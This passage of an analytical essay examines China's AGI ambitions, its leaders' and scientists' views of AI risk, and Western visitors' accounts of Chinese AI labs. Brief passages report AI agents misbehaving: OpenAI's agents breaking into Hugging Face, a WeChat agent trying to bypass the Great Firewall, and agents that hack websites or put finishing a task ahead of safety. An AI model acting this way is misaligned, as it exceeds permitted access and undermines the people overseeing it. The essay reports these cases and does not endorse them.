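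An outsider can therefore be very confident that some Chinese companies want AGI, and fairly confident that most of the leading ones are trying to automate part of their own research. It is harder to say how many want superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe in AGI but take artificial superintelligence less seriously. Most public statements fit this, but Wu's speech is an obvious exception. A company could also want superintelligence without wanting to build it before the Americans do. Chinese executives usually talk about AGI as a scientific and commercial goal, and seldom as a way to disarm the United States.

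### Scientists with a different idea of AGI

Many of China's most senior AI scientists think American laboratories have the wrong idea of intelligence. They expect AGI to need embodied AI, which controls a robot and learns from the results of its actions. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who began studying this in the 1980s, describes three stages in which language models interact with people, then AI agents with virtual worlds, and finally robots with the physical world. Zhu Song-chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants machines to acquire values from human examples as they learn to live among people.

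On this view, AGI will take longer than American executives expect, because robots learn more slowly than software and factories take time to build. A sudden lead is also less likely, because a robot has to wait for the results of its actions, while a program that rewrites itself might improve overnight. There is no consensus, however. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, also considers embodied AI crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation.

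Others doubt that chasing AGI is worthwhile. Gong Ke, who leads an institute on China's AI strategy, thinks getting useful AI to everyone matters more. After President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that changing the name would do nothing about the technology's economic weaknesses. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang thinks enormous corporate spending has brought few gains outside the technology industry.

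Chinese scientists also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and some are as worried as the most worried researchers in California. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a forum in Beijing in July 2026 that there had always been a risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction (Guancha's *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”* (2026)). In February, the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, had published a long interview with him. China Daily's English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), is subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

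In the Chinese text, 人民日报 (2026), Zeng thinks that training on human feedback, one of the ways developers currently make models behave well, will probably fail with superintelligence. He would prefer an AI that developed its own moral intuition and empathy to one that merely followed rules from outside. He also says that a country might create the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for all of humanity would require international cooperation. This argument against racing appeared in China's most official newspaper.

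Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on some nearer dangers. In April, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua joined the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio and others in London. Their joint statement warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill could have some of the hacking abilities of states, according to Tsinghua's account, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). But Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI.

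Scientists' opinions are the easiest to learn, since scientists publish papers, give talks and attend foreign conferences. Their influence on the government is much less clear. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, at a session led by Xi Jinping. Zheng believes AGI must sense, act on and adjust to its physical and social surroundings, not just process data. The new plan's emphasis on robots and groups of agents resembles what scientists like Zheng had been saying, and Qian takes this as a sign that their ideas are reaching the top leaders. But the leaders may want robots for more ordinary reasons, such as a shrinking workforce. State-backed laboratories also present their AGI research as part of AI+, so some of the money for diffusion probably pays for AGI research.

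### What the Party leadership fears

China's leaders have been worrying more about AI for several years, though not always about the same things as Americans. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to international competition and technological progress. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

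Xi also distinguished between AI's "inherent" and "secondary" risks. Experts writing in DigiChina's *Forum* think this could show a growing worry that AI systems will behave unpredictably. They also say that, judging by an essay Qiushi published just before the speech, the Party seems to be adopting a broad idea of human control that includes protecting people's judgement and power in a world full of AI. Western safety debates focus more on the risk of extinction.

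For the Party, control also means political control. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay warning that AI could threaten both the Party's hold on power and the country's stability, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing is more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart than of AI acting on its own. But officials have also prepared for some of the loss-of-control risks that worry American researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

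The journal Qiushi published its strongest warning on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. It said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

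Readers disagree about how significant the article is. Its term 智能爆发 can also mean a "burst" of intelligence, and some Chinese readers take it in that looser sense. The article would then endorse the American theory less strongly, though its warning about human survival does not depend on the translation. Others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article also does not call for slowing down.

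The warning had a precedent. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Qiushi's website published an article under the name Zhong Yan, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). It explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Zhong wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction, but firmly rejected giving up AI development and blamed the break-in partly on America's lack of attention to safety. The November article seems to have brought a similar concern into the journal itself, which carries more authority than its website.

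Extreme risk has probably become a respectable subject at a high level of the Party, because the Party's theory journal would be unlikely to print such a warning if senior officials thought it absurd. Showing that policy has changed would require stronger evidence, such as a new rule, a budget or a speech by Xi that went further than the one in July.

Fear of superintelligence would not necessarily stop China from building it, either. Anthropic and OpenAI warn about the dangers and build more powerful models anyway. An official who came to believe in an intelligence explosion might decide that nobody should start one, or that China had to start one first. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst whom Qian quotes, said in December 2025 that he was thankful China did not seem "that AGI-pilled", because a country that comes to the idea late might take dangerous steps to catch up. The Qiushi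 article is therefore less reassuring than it first looks. It shows some concern about safety, but it also suggests the leadership now has reason to think about what China could gain from superintelligence.

Outsiders can be fairly confident about the Chinese leadership's official priorities, because its plans, targets and limits on chip imports are all consistent with one another. Its private beliefs are much harder to know. A secret programme big enough to compete with the American laboratories would need a large share of China's scarce chips, and the companies that went without them would notice. But a small military research project, or a private decision to begin a large one once Huawei can make enough chips, might leave no visible trace.

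## What have visitors to Chinese AI companies reported?

Western visitors to Chinese AI companies have mostly met young engineers who admire American laboratories, use American software and want more American chips. These engineers rarely talked about beating the United States. But several visitors also reported findings that would worry an American official, including state investment in leading companies and limited safety work at some of them.

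### The tour of spring 2026

Six of the fullest accounts come from a single trip. In late April and early May 2026, SAIL Media took a group of American and British writers and researchers around Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen for nine days. They met staff from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance and other developers in conference rooms, in hotel lobbies and over pizza. Many conversations were off the record, so the visitors often reported remarks without naming the speaker or the company.

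Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, described his visit to Chinese AI laboratories in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. He found that many of the people doing the core work were students. Chinese laboratories treat them as full members of the team, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships. Lambert thought young researchers with little ego suited the job, because a good language model depends on many small improvements, and even a brilliant person's idea sometimes has to be left out for the good of the model.

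Kevin Xu explained in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that these internships last one or two years and come with full access to data and computing power. Xu wrote that universities agree to them because they don't have enough chips for their students' experiments, and the companies let the students publish.

Lambert heard rival laboratories speak of one another with respect, although an employee at one later replied that tribalism was real. Everyone admired DeepSeek's research and feared competition from ByteDance. Nearly every developer used Claude to write software, despite Anthropic's ban. The laboratories were all short of Nvidia chips and wanted to buy more. They spoke well of Huawei's chips for running models but preferred Nvidia's for training.

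Lambert concluded that the industry had "no master plan". Even Meituan, a delivery company, and Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, train their own general-purpose models, while similar American companies would buy a service instead. Lambert thought they wanted to control the technology they depend on. People often mentioned government help to him, and districts of Beijing compete to attract technology companies, but he learned too little to judge how much the help was worth.

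Lambert's companions drew other lessons. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by a British writer, was more sceptical and asked why the companies had agreed to the meetings. The Beijing News, a Chinese newspaper, had quoted an anonymous source who called the tour "a good opportunity to spread the influence" of Chinese models abroad. Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, argued in *Mandate of AI* (2026) that the state decides what AI is for and the companies build it. Kai Williams focused on the shortage of computing power in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, citing an estimate that OpenAI has about as much as the entire Chinese industry.

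Matt White, the chief technology officer of the foundation behind PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI, joined the group for eight days. He had known people at the laboratories for years and met the DeepSeek team twice. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) contradicts his companions' accounts on some simple matters. White described researchers who arrive at 10 or 11 and leave at 7, and saw about six engineers at their desks on a holiday weekend, while Xu described people who worked through a national holiday and had probably slept on cots in the office. White thought talented Chinese researchers were coming home or never leaving, but a founder told Wang that the best were "still running away from China". These observations could all be accurate, since companies differ, but they are a poor basis for general claims about how hard Chinese engineers work or where the best researchers go.

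### Visits with other hosts

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and Stanford's Hoover Institution took a delegation to Beijing for a week in November 2025. Unlike the spring group, the delegates met senior officials who negotiate with the United States. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing* (2025) reported that these officials were very pleased with relations after the Trump–Xi summit that October. The delegates also toured an advanced factory and rode in robotaxis for nearly an hour. They concluded that China was putting AI to use faster than the United States, and that members of Congress should visit and see for themselves.

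For *How China Caught Up on AI* (Campbell, 2026), Charlie Campbell of TIME interviewed four company heads on the record: He Xiaopeng of the car and robot maker XPeng, Yan Junjie of MiniMax, Robin Li of the search company Baidu and Peng Zhihui of the robot maker Agibot. He also visited the AI scientist Zhu Song-chun at Peking University. Readers can hold named executives to what they say, but executives talking to an American magazine are also promoting their companies. Campbell suggested that real-world adoption may decide who leads, and that China has lower costs, more engineers and a supportive state.

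In July 2026, three contributors to the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai and reported on its exhibition, panels and private conversations in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Alvin Wang Graylin concluded that Chinese companies had learned to manage the chip shortage. Practitioners told him that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that companies still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia hardware outside China.

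Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, went to the same conference during a two-week trip to Beijing and Shanghai. He paid his own way and agreed not to name the people he met. In the first part of the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he acknowledged that most of them spoke English, which made them an unusual group.

### Does the state direct the companies?

Lambert saw no sign of the central government influencing technical decisions, and company leaders told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models. Both accounts conflict with some Westerners' belief that Chinese AI companies carry out orders from Beijing. Xu heard commercial arguments for and against publishing models. Some companies preferred to charge for access to models with more than a trillion parameters, and saw no point in giving them away because nobody can run one on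 a personal machine. Others thought that publishing a model of that size proved they were among the leading companies.

Local governments mostly help AI companies. In Shanghai, Agibot pays no rent or tax on its premises, according to Campbell. Graylin found that cities also provide some computing power and, more valuably, access to local leaders. Regional leaders are assessed on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, so they want successful AI companies. The resulting competition between cities may help explain why China has so many rival models.

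The accounts differ on how much the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI services, intervenes in the industry. China Chatbot reported, from a late-night conversation, that the agency was leaving the industry alone for now and that companies were rushing to do as much as they could before officials intervened. Labenz reported in the second part of *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) that companies deal with the agency every week and sometimes every day. He also pointed out that in 2023 the government stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots for about six months while it wrote standards. Both reports may be right, since an agency can talk to companies constantly and order them to do little, but a single conversation is weak evidence that the CAC is hands-off.

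The state also has more direct kinds of power. One founder told Wang that buying Huawei chips was compulsory, then added, "But we don't use Huawei chips." A state fund that normally finances chipmaking was the lead investor in DeepSeek, and by July Graylin was describing DeepSeek as partly state-owned. Central and local governments were seeking shares in other startups. Companies that planned to do business abroad often resisted because state ownership can hurt them in foreign markets.

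During the spring tour, China's planning agency made two decisions that White considered more important than an ordinary trade dispute. It privately told Moonshot, ByteDance and others to refuse American investment unless they had government approval. It also ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a startup that Chinese engineers had founded and then moved to Singapore. The visitors' evidence suggests that the government lets AI companies design their own models but can decide who invests in the companies and whether foreigners may buy them.

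### Do Chinese engineers only copy?

The Atlantic Council delegation had heard congressional staff say that China doesn't innovate, and came back convinced that this view was out of date. Delegates who knew the American robotaxi service Waymo thought Pony.ai, its Chinese rival, gave a better ride, though that is little evidence about the quality of Chinese language models.

White gave more relevant examples. DeepSeek devised GRPO, a method of training models to reason by trial and error, and many other laboratories have adopted it. Moonshot used an outside researcher's idea to develop MuonClip, which makes training more efficient, and DeepSeek later used it too. Chinese companies also devote many of their scarce chips to experiments. Some told Xu that they used three of every five chips for research and only two for training the models they release.

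Even so, China Chatbot found more emulation than innovation. DeepSeek's founder began hiring language model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular, and one researcher told the group about relying on Western evaluations to judge new models because Chinese tests had a poor reputation. Lambert thought Chinese teams were especially good at problems that others had already shown to be solvable. Some technical leaders doubted that a more ambitious research culture would develop soon, because it would require changes to education and incentives. Zhang Chi, who worked at ByteDance's AI laboratory from 2025 to 2026, described the shortcuts that Chinese laboratories take to catch up and said the gap with the best American laboratories was growing (Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*).

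American companies have usually been the first to show what kind of product is possible, and Chinese companies have then found cheaper ways to build it. Some of those ways are original, so the claim that Chinese engineers only copy is wrong about their methods, though it is closer to the truth about how they choose which kinds of products to build.

### Do researchers see themselves as fighting America?

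The visitors agreed most on whether people in Chinese AI saw themselves as being in a race. Wang wrote that they "simply don't think about the race at all", and that almost nobody in the laboratories considered them equal to Silicon Valley. Several companies proudly showed the spring group screenshots of famous Americans praising their models. Labenz, who travelled separately two months later, also found that nobody talked about a race (the third part of *Nathan Goes to China* (2026)). His report is particularly useful as separate evidence, because the members of the spring group had attended many of the same meetings.

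When the spring visitors asked what AGI meant, researchers at several companies gave almost the same answer, AI that could replace them. Xu thought they were curious and unafraid, while Wang thought they were being cautious, because predicting that a machine will take your own job is a safe thing to say to foreigners who might publish it. The executives Campbell met also played down grand ambitions. Robin Li said he didn't think about AGI a lot, and Yan said his real competitors were the big technology companies in China and elsewhere.

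The visitors also disagreed about why so few researchers wanted to discuss AI's effects on society. Lambert first attributed it to humility, then corrected his article to say that the researchers had grown up in a system that discourages debate about how society should change. Wang thought temperament had little to do with it, because in China such questions are left to the state and the academics it funds.

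Politeness may have hidden some resentment, since a host would be unlikely to tell American guests what the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu wrote about Anthropic that September. Chinese officials were more openly competitive than engineers. Those who met the Atlantic Council delegation were confident that China's control of rare earths, metals needed for many advanced products, gave it power over Washington. One man spoke to Labenz at length about US-China relations and said, "There could be war. I'm really worried about that."

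### Does nobody there work on safety?

Visitors' conclusions about safety depended largely on whether they spoke to companies or universities. China Chatbot reports that technicians at Moonshot called safety research "overrated" and said that a company with so few chips had little reason to study the dangers of superintelligence. White found safety researchers at most of the big laboratories, but they worked mainly on content moderation, regulations and misuse. Graylin also found that companies treated safety as a matter of obeying rules and largely ignored the risk of losing control of AI.

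Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe, because companies short of computing power have less of it for testing. This may be true, but a company that wanted more chips would also say it. Xu heard a different explanation, that researchers want AI to be safe but think ensuring its safety is the government's job.

Some company staff were working on safety because their own products misbehaved. A developer who trained AI agents told the China Chatbot author that the hardest problem was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, drawing on work by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Ant Group, the payments company, has a model safety team, whose head spoke to a reporter for South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026). (Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba, which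 owns the newspaper.)

Universities and public institutes are doing much more. The same reporter met researchers from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, which is developing ways for outsiders to test models. In July, Labenz attended the opening of a safety hub at Tsinghua University, where researchers said METR and other Western groups had inspired them. Triolo, Graylin and colleagues described a growing network of institutions that test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, so its tests may have little effect on what companies do.

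Labenz set out to rebut the claim that China doesn't care about safety, but he conceded that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the best American ones. He also found that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American advantage. Anthropic sponsors his podcast, which is a reason to check the comparison. He bases it on 47 models' published scores from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, and on an American group's tests of how easily people can get around models' safeguards.

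### What should worry a reader

Weak safeguards matter more when a company publishes its model, because anyone can then remove them. Labenz thinks Chinese officials are comfortable with open models partly because they believe they could get a dangerous one off the Chinese internet by pressing cloud companies and using electricity records to find hidden data centres. No other government could do this, and copies abroad would remain. A Chinese policy expert told the China Chatbot group about worries that any individual can now drive progress in frontier models. When the author asked whether open models were therefore a concern, the expert paused and said no.

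Commercial pressure is pushing Chinese companies to quickly sell agents that their own engineers find hard to control. When China Chatbot tested an agent running inside Tencent's WeChat, the agent began trying to get past the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul never published the risk plans they had promised, which Labenz called a real failure.

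The engineers' friendliness is also little evidence of how the state will use what they build. A former officer of the People's Liberation Army told Campbell that AI "features very prominently in Chinese military strategy". Campbell also noted that the United States had sanctioned four AI companies for their roles in the surveillance and repression of Muslim minorities. None of the spring group's accounts describes a visit to a military laboratory or a police supplier.

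China may not be as far ahead in using AI as the Atlantic Council delegation thought. Its members saw a model factory and a fleet of robotaxis. China Chatbot reported on ordinary life and quoted one person who put the spread of AI at "not even at 10 percent", against an official target of 70% for 2027. The head of public relations at a company selling AI gadgets owned only two AI toys and a translator. At the Shanghai conference, Labenz saw many robots standing idle and found that a person was steering one that seemed to walk by itself. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who studies how technologies spread, told Campbell that the United States was well placed for what would be a "diffusion marathon".

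### Reporting on China from documents

Some of the most useful reporting doesn't depend on a host. Ding has long published translations of Chinese writing about AI in the newsletter ChinAI, whose readers help choose what he translates. *ChinAI #343* covered a report on AI safety from CAICT, a state research institute. A later issue, ChinAI (2026), reported that CAICT had invited companies to submit their models for safety tests in June and July and planned to publish the results.

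Concordia AI publishes an annual report on Chinese AI safety and a database of research papers. According to Labenz, the database shows Chinese output rising from a couple of safety papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 by mid-2026, which is strong evidence against the belief that nobody in China works on AI safety. One issue of Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, described a less reassuring report from a major state-affiliated think tank, which took the risk of losing control of AGI seriously but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against hackers. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reported Chinese research on agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety, much like the ones the developer on the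 spring tour was struggling to control.

Documents can also be less suspect than interviews. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches given to audiences in China and not promoted abroad, so the speakers probably weren't trying to reassure foreigners. For *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, Epoch AI read advertisements from six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, and found that they still relied on Nvidia while exploring Chinese alternatives. The visitors had heard the same in person. Companies have good reason to be accurate in job advertisements because they need to hire people who can work with the chips they have.

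## Can first-hand reporting correct exaggerated fears?

First-hand reporting can correct some exaggerated fears of Chinese AI, mainly those based on false ideas about the people who build it. It can do little about fears of secret programmes, or of decisions that China's leaders have not yet made. The case for relying on it has four premises:

- Some fears of Chinese AI rest on false beliefs.
- Visitors can observe facts that show these beliefs to be false.
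- Their accounts reach the people who decide policy.
- Those people then change their minds.

Some fears clearly rest on false beliefs, such as the belief that nobody in China works on AI safety. But false beliefs can also be too comforting. According to the Atlantic Council's account of its trip to Beijing, congressional staff had said before the trip that China doesn't innovate. Those staff were underestimating a rival, and accurate reporting would probably have made them more worried.

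### What a visitor can and cannot see

Visitors are well placed to learn how people work, what they are short of and why they took their jobs. Statements that are awkward for the speaker are the most believable. One founder admitted that his company had to buy Huawei chips but didn't use them, which could annoy officials. An engineer who tells American guests that he never thinks about racing America takes no such risk, and he might say the same even if he thought about it constantly.

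It is harder to give a merely polite answer to a question about competitors. One reader of Nathan Lambert's account in Interconnects had made a separate trip to Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen in late 2025, where most of the entrepreneurs they met named other Chinese startups, rather than American ones, as their main competitors.

Visitors also avoid some questions out of politeness. Kevin Xu wrote in Interconnected that some laboratories were perhaps using smuggled chips, but that the spring group did not press its hosts because "we had no interest in being naughty guests". China Chatbot noted that the group usually met just a few people at each company, so nobody could tell whether those people were typical.

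Public statements are sometimes more revealing than conversations. The heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are working towards AGI, but *Mandate of AI* reports that in person, researchers spoke only of wanting AI to replace them. A visitor who ignored the public statements would have underestimated the companies' ambitions.

A friendly visit to a commercial laboratory is very weak evidence about secret programmes. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a hidden state project to build superintelligence. A visit will find nothing if there is no project, but perhaps 90% of visits will also find nothing if there is one, because the engineers don't know about it or won't say. By Bayes' rule, a visit that finds nothing lowers the analyst's estimate only from 20% to about 18%. Visits are weak evidence about military work for the same reason.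 Even candid engineers also can't say what the Politburo will want in three years.

### The replies to Lambert

The response to Lambert's article shows how a visitor can make mistakes and how readers can help correct them. Lambert wrote that off-the-record conversations in China revealed "nothing but respect for peers", and that America's cut-throat talk about geopolitics had not affected the researchers at all. A reader who claimed to work at one of the laboratories he had mentioned disputed the first point on Interconnects, writing that tribalism between the laboratories was real and that Lambert may have missed it because "people did not want to show it to a visitor".

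Outsiders can't confirm who wrote the reply. It was also about rivalry between Chinese companies, and did not say that their staff were hostile to the United States. The writer thought this rivalry was probably less dramatic than in some American laboratories. But people who hide from a guest their quarrels with other companies would probably also hide any resentment of the guest's country. Lambert could reliably report that his hosts were warm towards him, but he had much less basis for saying that geopolitics had not affected them.

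The same reader doubted that China's engineering culture alone would help it "build a superintelligence", because that would also require people mature enough to take responsibility for it. One comment is weak evidence of any company's plans, but this reader did discuss superintelligence as something China might build. Most of the visitors heard no such discussion in their meetings.

Lambert also corrected his own explanation of why few researchers had much to say about AI's effects on society. He had first attributed this to "extreme humility". In a note in Interconnects dated 7 May, he wrote that humility might play a part, but that the system in which the researchers grew up and succeeded had also shaped the habit. He printed the deleted words at the end of the article so readers could compare the two versions.

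The new explanation accounts for the same observation but has different implications for policy. Researchers who are silent out of humility might speak up once they knew more about the risks, but those who have learned to leave such questions to the state might stay silent even if it chose a dangerous goal.

Lambert's article could be corrected this way because he named the companies, published where their staff could reply, and was willing to revise it. Chinese readers may have had less opportunity to discuss the trip. Another commenter linked to an article about it by QbitAI (量子位), a widely read Chinese AI outlet, but according to a later comment, the article "got banned". No commenter said who removed it or why.

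### Fewer reporters, more guests

Short visits matter more now that so few American reporters live in China. In March 2020, according to ChinaFile's *When China Reporters Can't Report from China* (2020), Beijing told American journalists with expiring press credentials at The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post to hand them in and prepare to leave. More than 260 journalists applied to accompany President Trump to Beijing in May 2026. The full-time foreign press corps there was then the smallest in decades, according to The Wire China's *No Country for American Reporters* (2026).

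Visas affect what reporters can find out. A J-1 visa lets a foreign correspondent live in China for a year or more, come and go freely and open a bank account. The newsletter essay *Beijing restricts journalists, yes, but foreign media keeps self-sabotaging too* describes a push to move reporters onto the J-2, which is for temporary visits. A reporter on a J-2 shares some problems with a guest on a company tour, including too little time to find people no company has selected.

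Correspondents who remain work under pressure. In the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Media Freedoms Report 2025* (2026), 94% of respondents said that reporting conditions usually or almost always fell short of international standards, and 64% said that police or other officials had obstructed them. Four in ten had cancelled reporting trips or interviews because of pressure from the authorities, according to The Wire China. In the club's *Media Freedoms Report 2024* (2025), half of the correspondents said they had seen more "red lines" around risky subjects in the past year, including some subjects that had once been routine.

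A reporter can also be punished for something a colleague did. In February 2026 China expelled Vivian Wang of The New York Times over a newspaper event featuring Taiwan's president, although Wang had no part in the interview (General, 2026, *AAJA condemns China expulsion of NY Times reporter Vivian Wang*). The newsletter essay instead describes the expulsion as personal and opportunistic, and says officials were gloating about it in private well before the news broke. On either account, other correspondents had a new reason to be careful.

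The United States has also restricted Chinese reporters. It revoked a Xinhua journalist's visa in retaliation for Vivian Wang's expulsion, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. In July the Trump administration announced that it would limit most foreign journalists' visas to 240 days and Chinese journalists' to 90. Washington had imposed the same 90-day limit in 2020 in response to China's treatment of American reporters (Associated Press, *China warns of reciprocal countermeasures after US shortens foreign journalist visas*, carried by WVAX). China's foreign ministry called the new rule a serious violation of a 2021 agreement between the two countries (Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to protect lawful rights, interests of Chinese journalists*, 2026).

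An American judge struck down the rule on 16 November, according to *US judge tosses new visa rules for foreign students, journalists* (The New Indian Express, 2026). If the rule had survived and China had retaliated, each country would have known less about the other.

### Limits on Chinese researchers' travel

Chinese scientists abroad can speak without a company press officer in the room, so they could provide a useful check on hosted tours, but travel is becoming harder for them. In May 2026, some leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). According to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese site Newtalk, officials extended the requirement in September to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short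 trips. The requirement was not a total ban, and it was unclear how many families it covered.

New national rules in China, in effect since 15 September, allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules and might endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that only actual cases would show outsiders how widely China used these powers.

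Beijing may simply want to stop trade secrets and talented people from reaching American companies. But the rules also give researchers a reason to be cautious when foreigners visit them in China. A researcher who needs a permit to attend next year's conference, or whose family needs one for a holiday, may prefer not to be quoted saying something surprising in an American newsletter.

### Do the accounts reach anyone who decides?

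Some visitors' accounts reach people who work on policy. The Atlantic Council and the Hoover Institution are close to officials in Washington, and China Chatbot's writer was about to join the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank. Lambert's readers, by contrast, mostly build or study AI models.

It is much harder to show that any account has changed a decision. No public evidence connects the spring trip to a change in American policy, and six months later the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules. The department may have read the accounts and drawn its own conclusion, since a report that Chinese laboratories are desperate for Nvidia chips also shows that the controls are working. Officials could accept every fact in Lambert's article and still disagree about whether to sell China more chips.

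A visit can also give someone new reasons to compete. The Atlantic Council's account concludes from the quality of Chinese technology that America should stop cutting science funding and compete harder. This may be sensible advice, but it would not calm anyone who feared losing a race.

For people who want something from the government, such as a budget, alarm is also more useful than a reassuring article about tired interns who like American software. *Mandate of AI* cites the writer Yi-Ling Liu on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

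### Does correcting a belief change a policy view?

People's factual beliefs about a rival often correlate with the policies they support toward it. In *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War*, Kull, Ramsay and Lewis (2003) asked Americans about three false claims: that the United States had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, that it had found clear evidence of close links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and that most of the world supported the war. Support for the war was 23% among those who believed none of the claims, 53% among those who believed one, 78% among those who believed two and 86% among those who believed all three.

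These figures don't prove that the false beliefs produced the support. People who already favoured the war may have accepted the claims because they justified it. If so, correcting the claims would have changed few minds about the war.

Nyhan and Reifler (2010) tested a correction on the same subject in *When Corrections Fail*. They gave students a mock news article in which President Bush described the threat from Iraq, and half of the students also read that an official report had found no weapons stockpiles. They then asked the students whether Iraq had possessed such weapons just before the invasion and then hidden or destroyed them. Among conservatives, about a third of those who had not read the correction agreed, compared with almost two-thirds of those who had. But the experiment had only 130 participants, and Nyhan and Reifler did not find the same result overall when they repeated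 it with different wording.

Wood and Porter (2019) looked for the same effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. They tested corrections on 52 politically divisive issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. No correction reliably made people more wrong, and most people moved towards the facts. Correcting an exaggerated claim about China is therefore unlikely to make readers believe it more strongly.

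Policy views are harder to change. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments. Telling Americans how many immigrants lived in the country reduced their overestimates but barely changed their attitudes to immigration. Immigration is a different subject, but Americans could likewise accept that Chinese AI is less advanced than they thought and still support strict chip controls.

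Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments with the American and Chinese publics for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*. They found that people in both countries tended to think in ways that contribute to a security dilemma. Asking people to consider a dispute from the other country's point of view helped less than many scholars had expected, and sometimes made them more hostile. The experiments tested empathy rather than factual correction, but they suggest that humanising portraits of engineers may not be enough.

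The source of a reassuring message matters too. In a street survey in the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues described a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When they attributed it to President Reagan, 90% of the Americans they asked thought it was even-handed or favourable to the United States. That fell to 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. On this evidence, an American is more likely to believe good news about Chinese AI from an American visitor than from a Chinese official. A rival government that understood this would have good reason to invite American visitors.

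No one seems to have run the most relevant experiment, which would give some American officials accurate information about Chinese AI, give others none, and ask both groups about export controls or safety rules. For now, experiments on the public are a reasonable substitute. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found that the two groups reacted more similarly than political scientists usually assume.

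### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The fear took hold after the Soviets tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

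Visitors to the Soviet Union, including Vice President Nixon in 1959, could not count its missiles. Asking their hosts would have made the exaggerated fears worse, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

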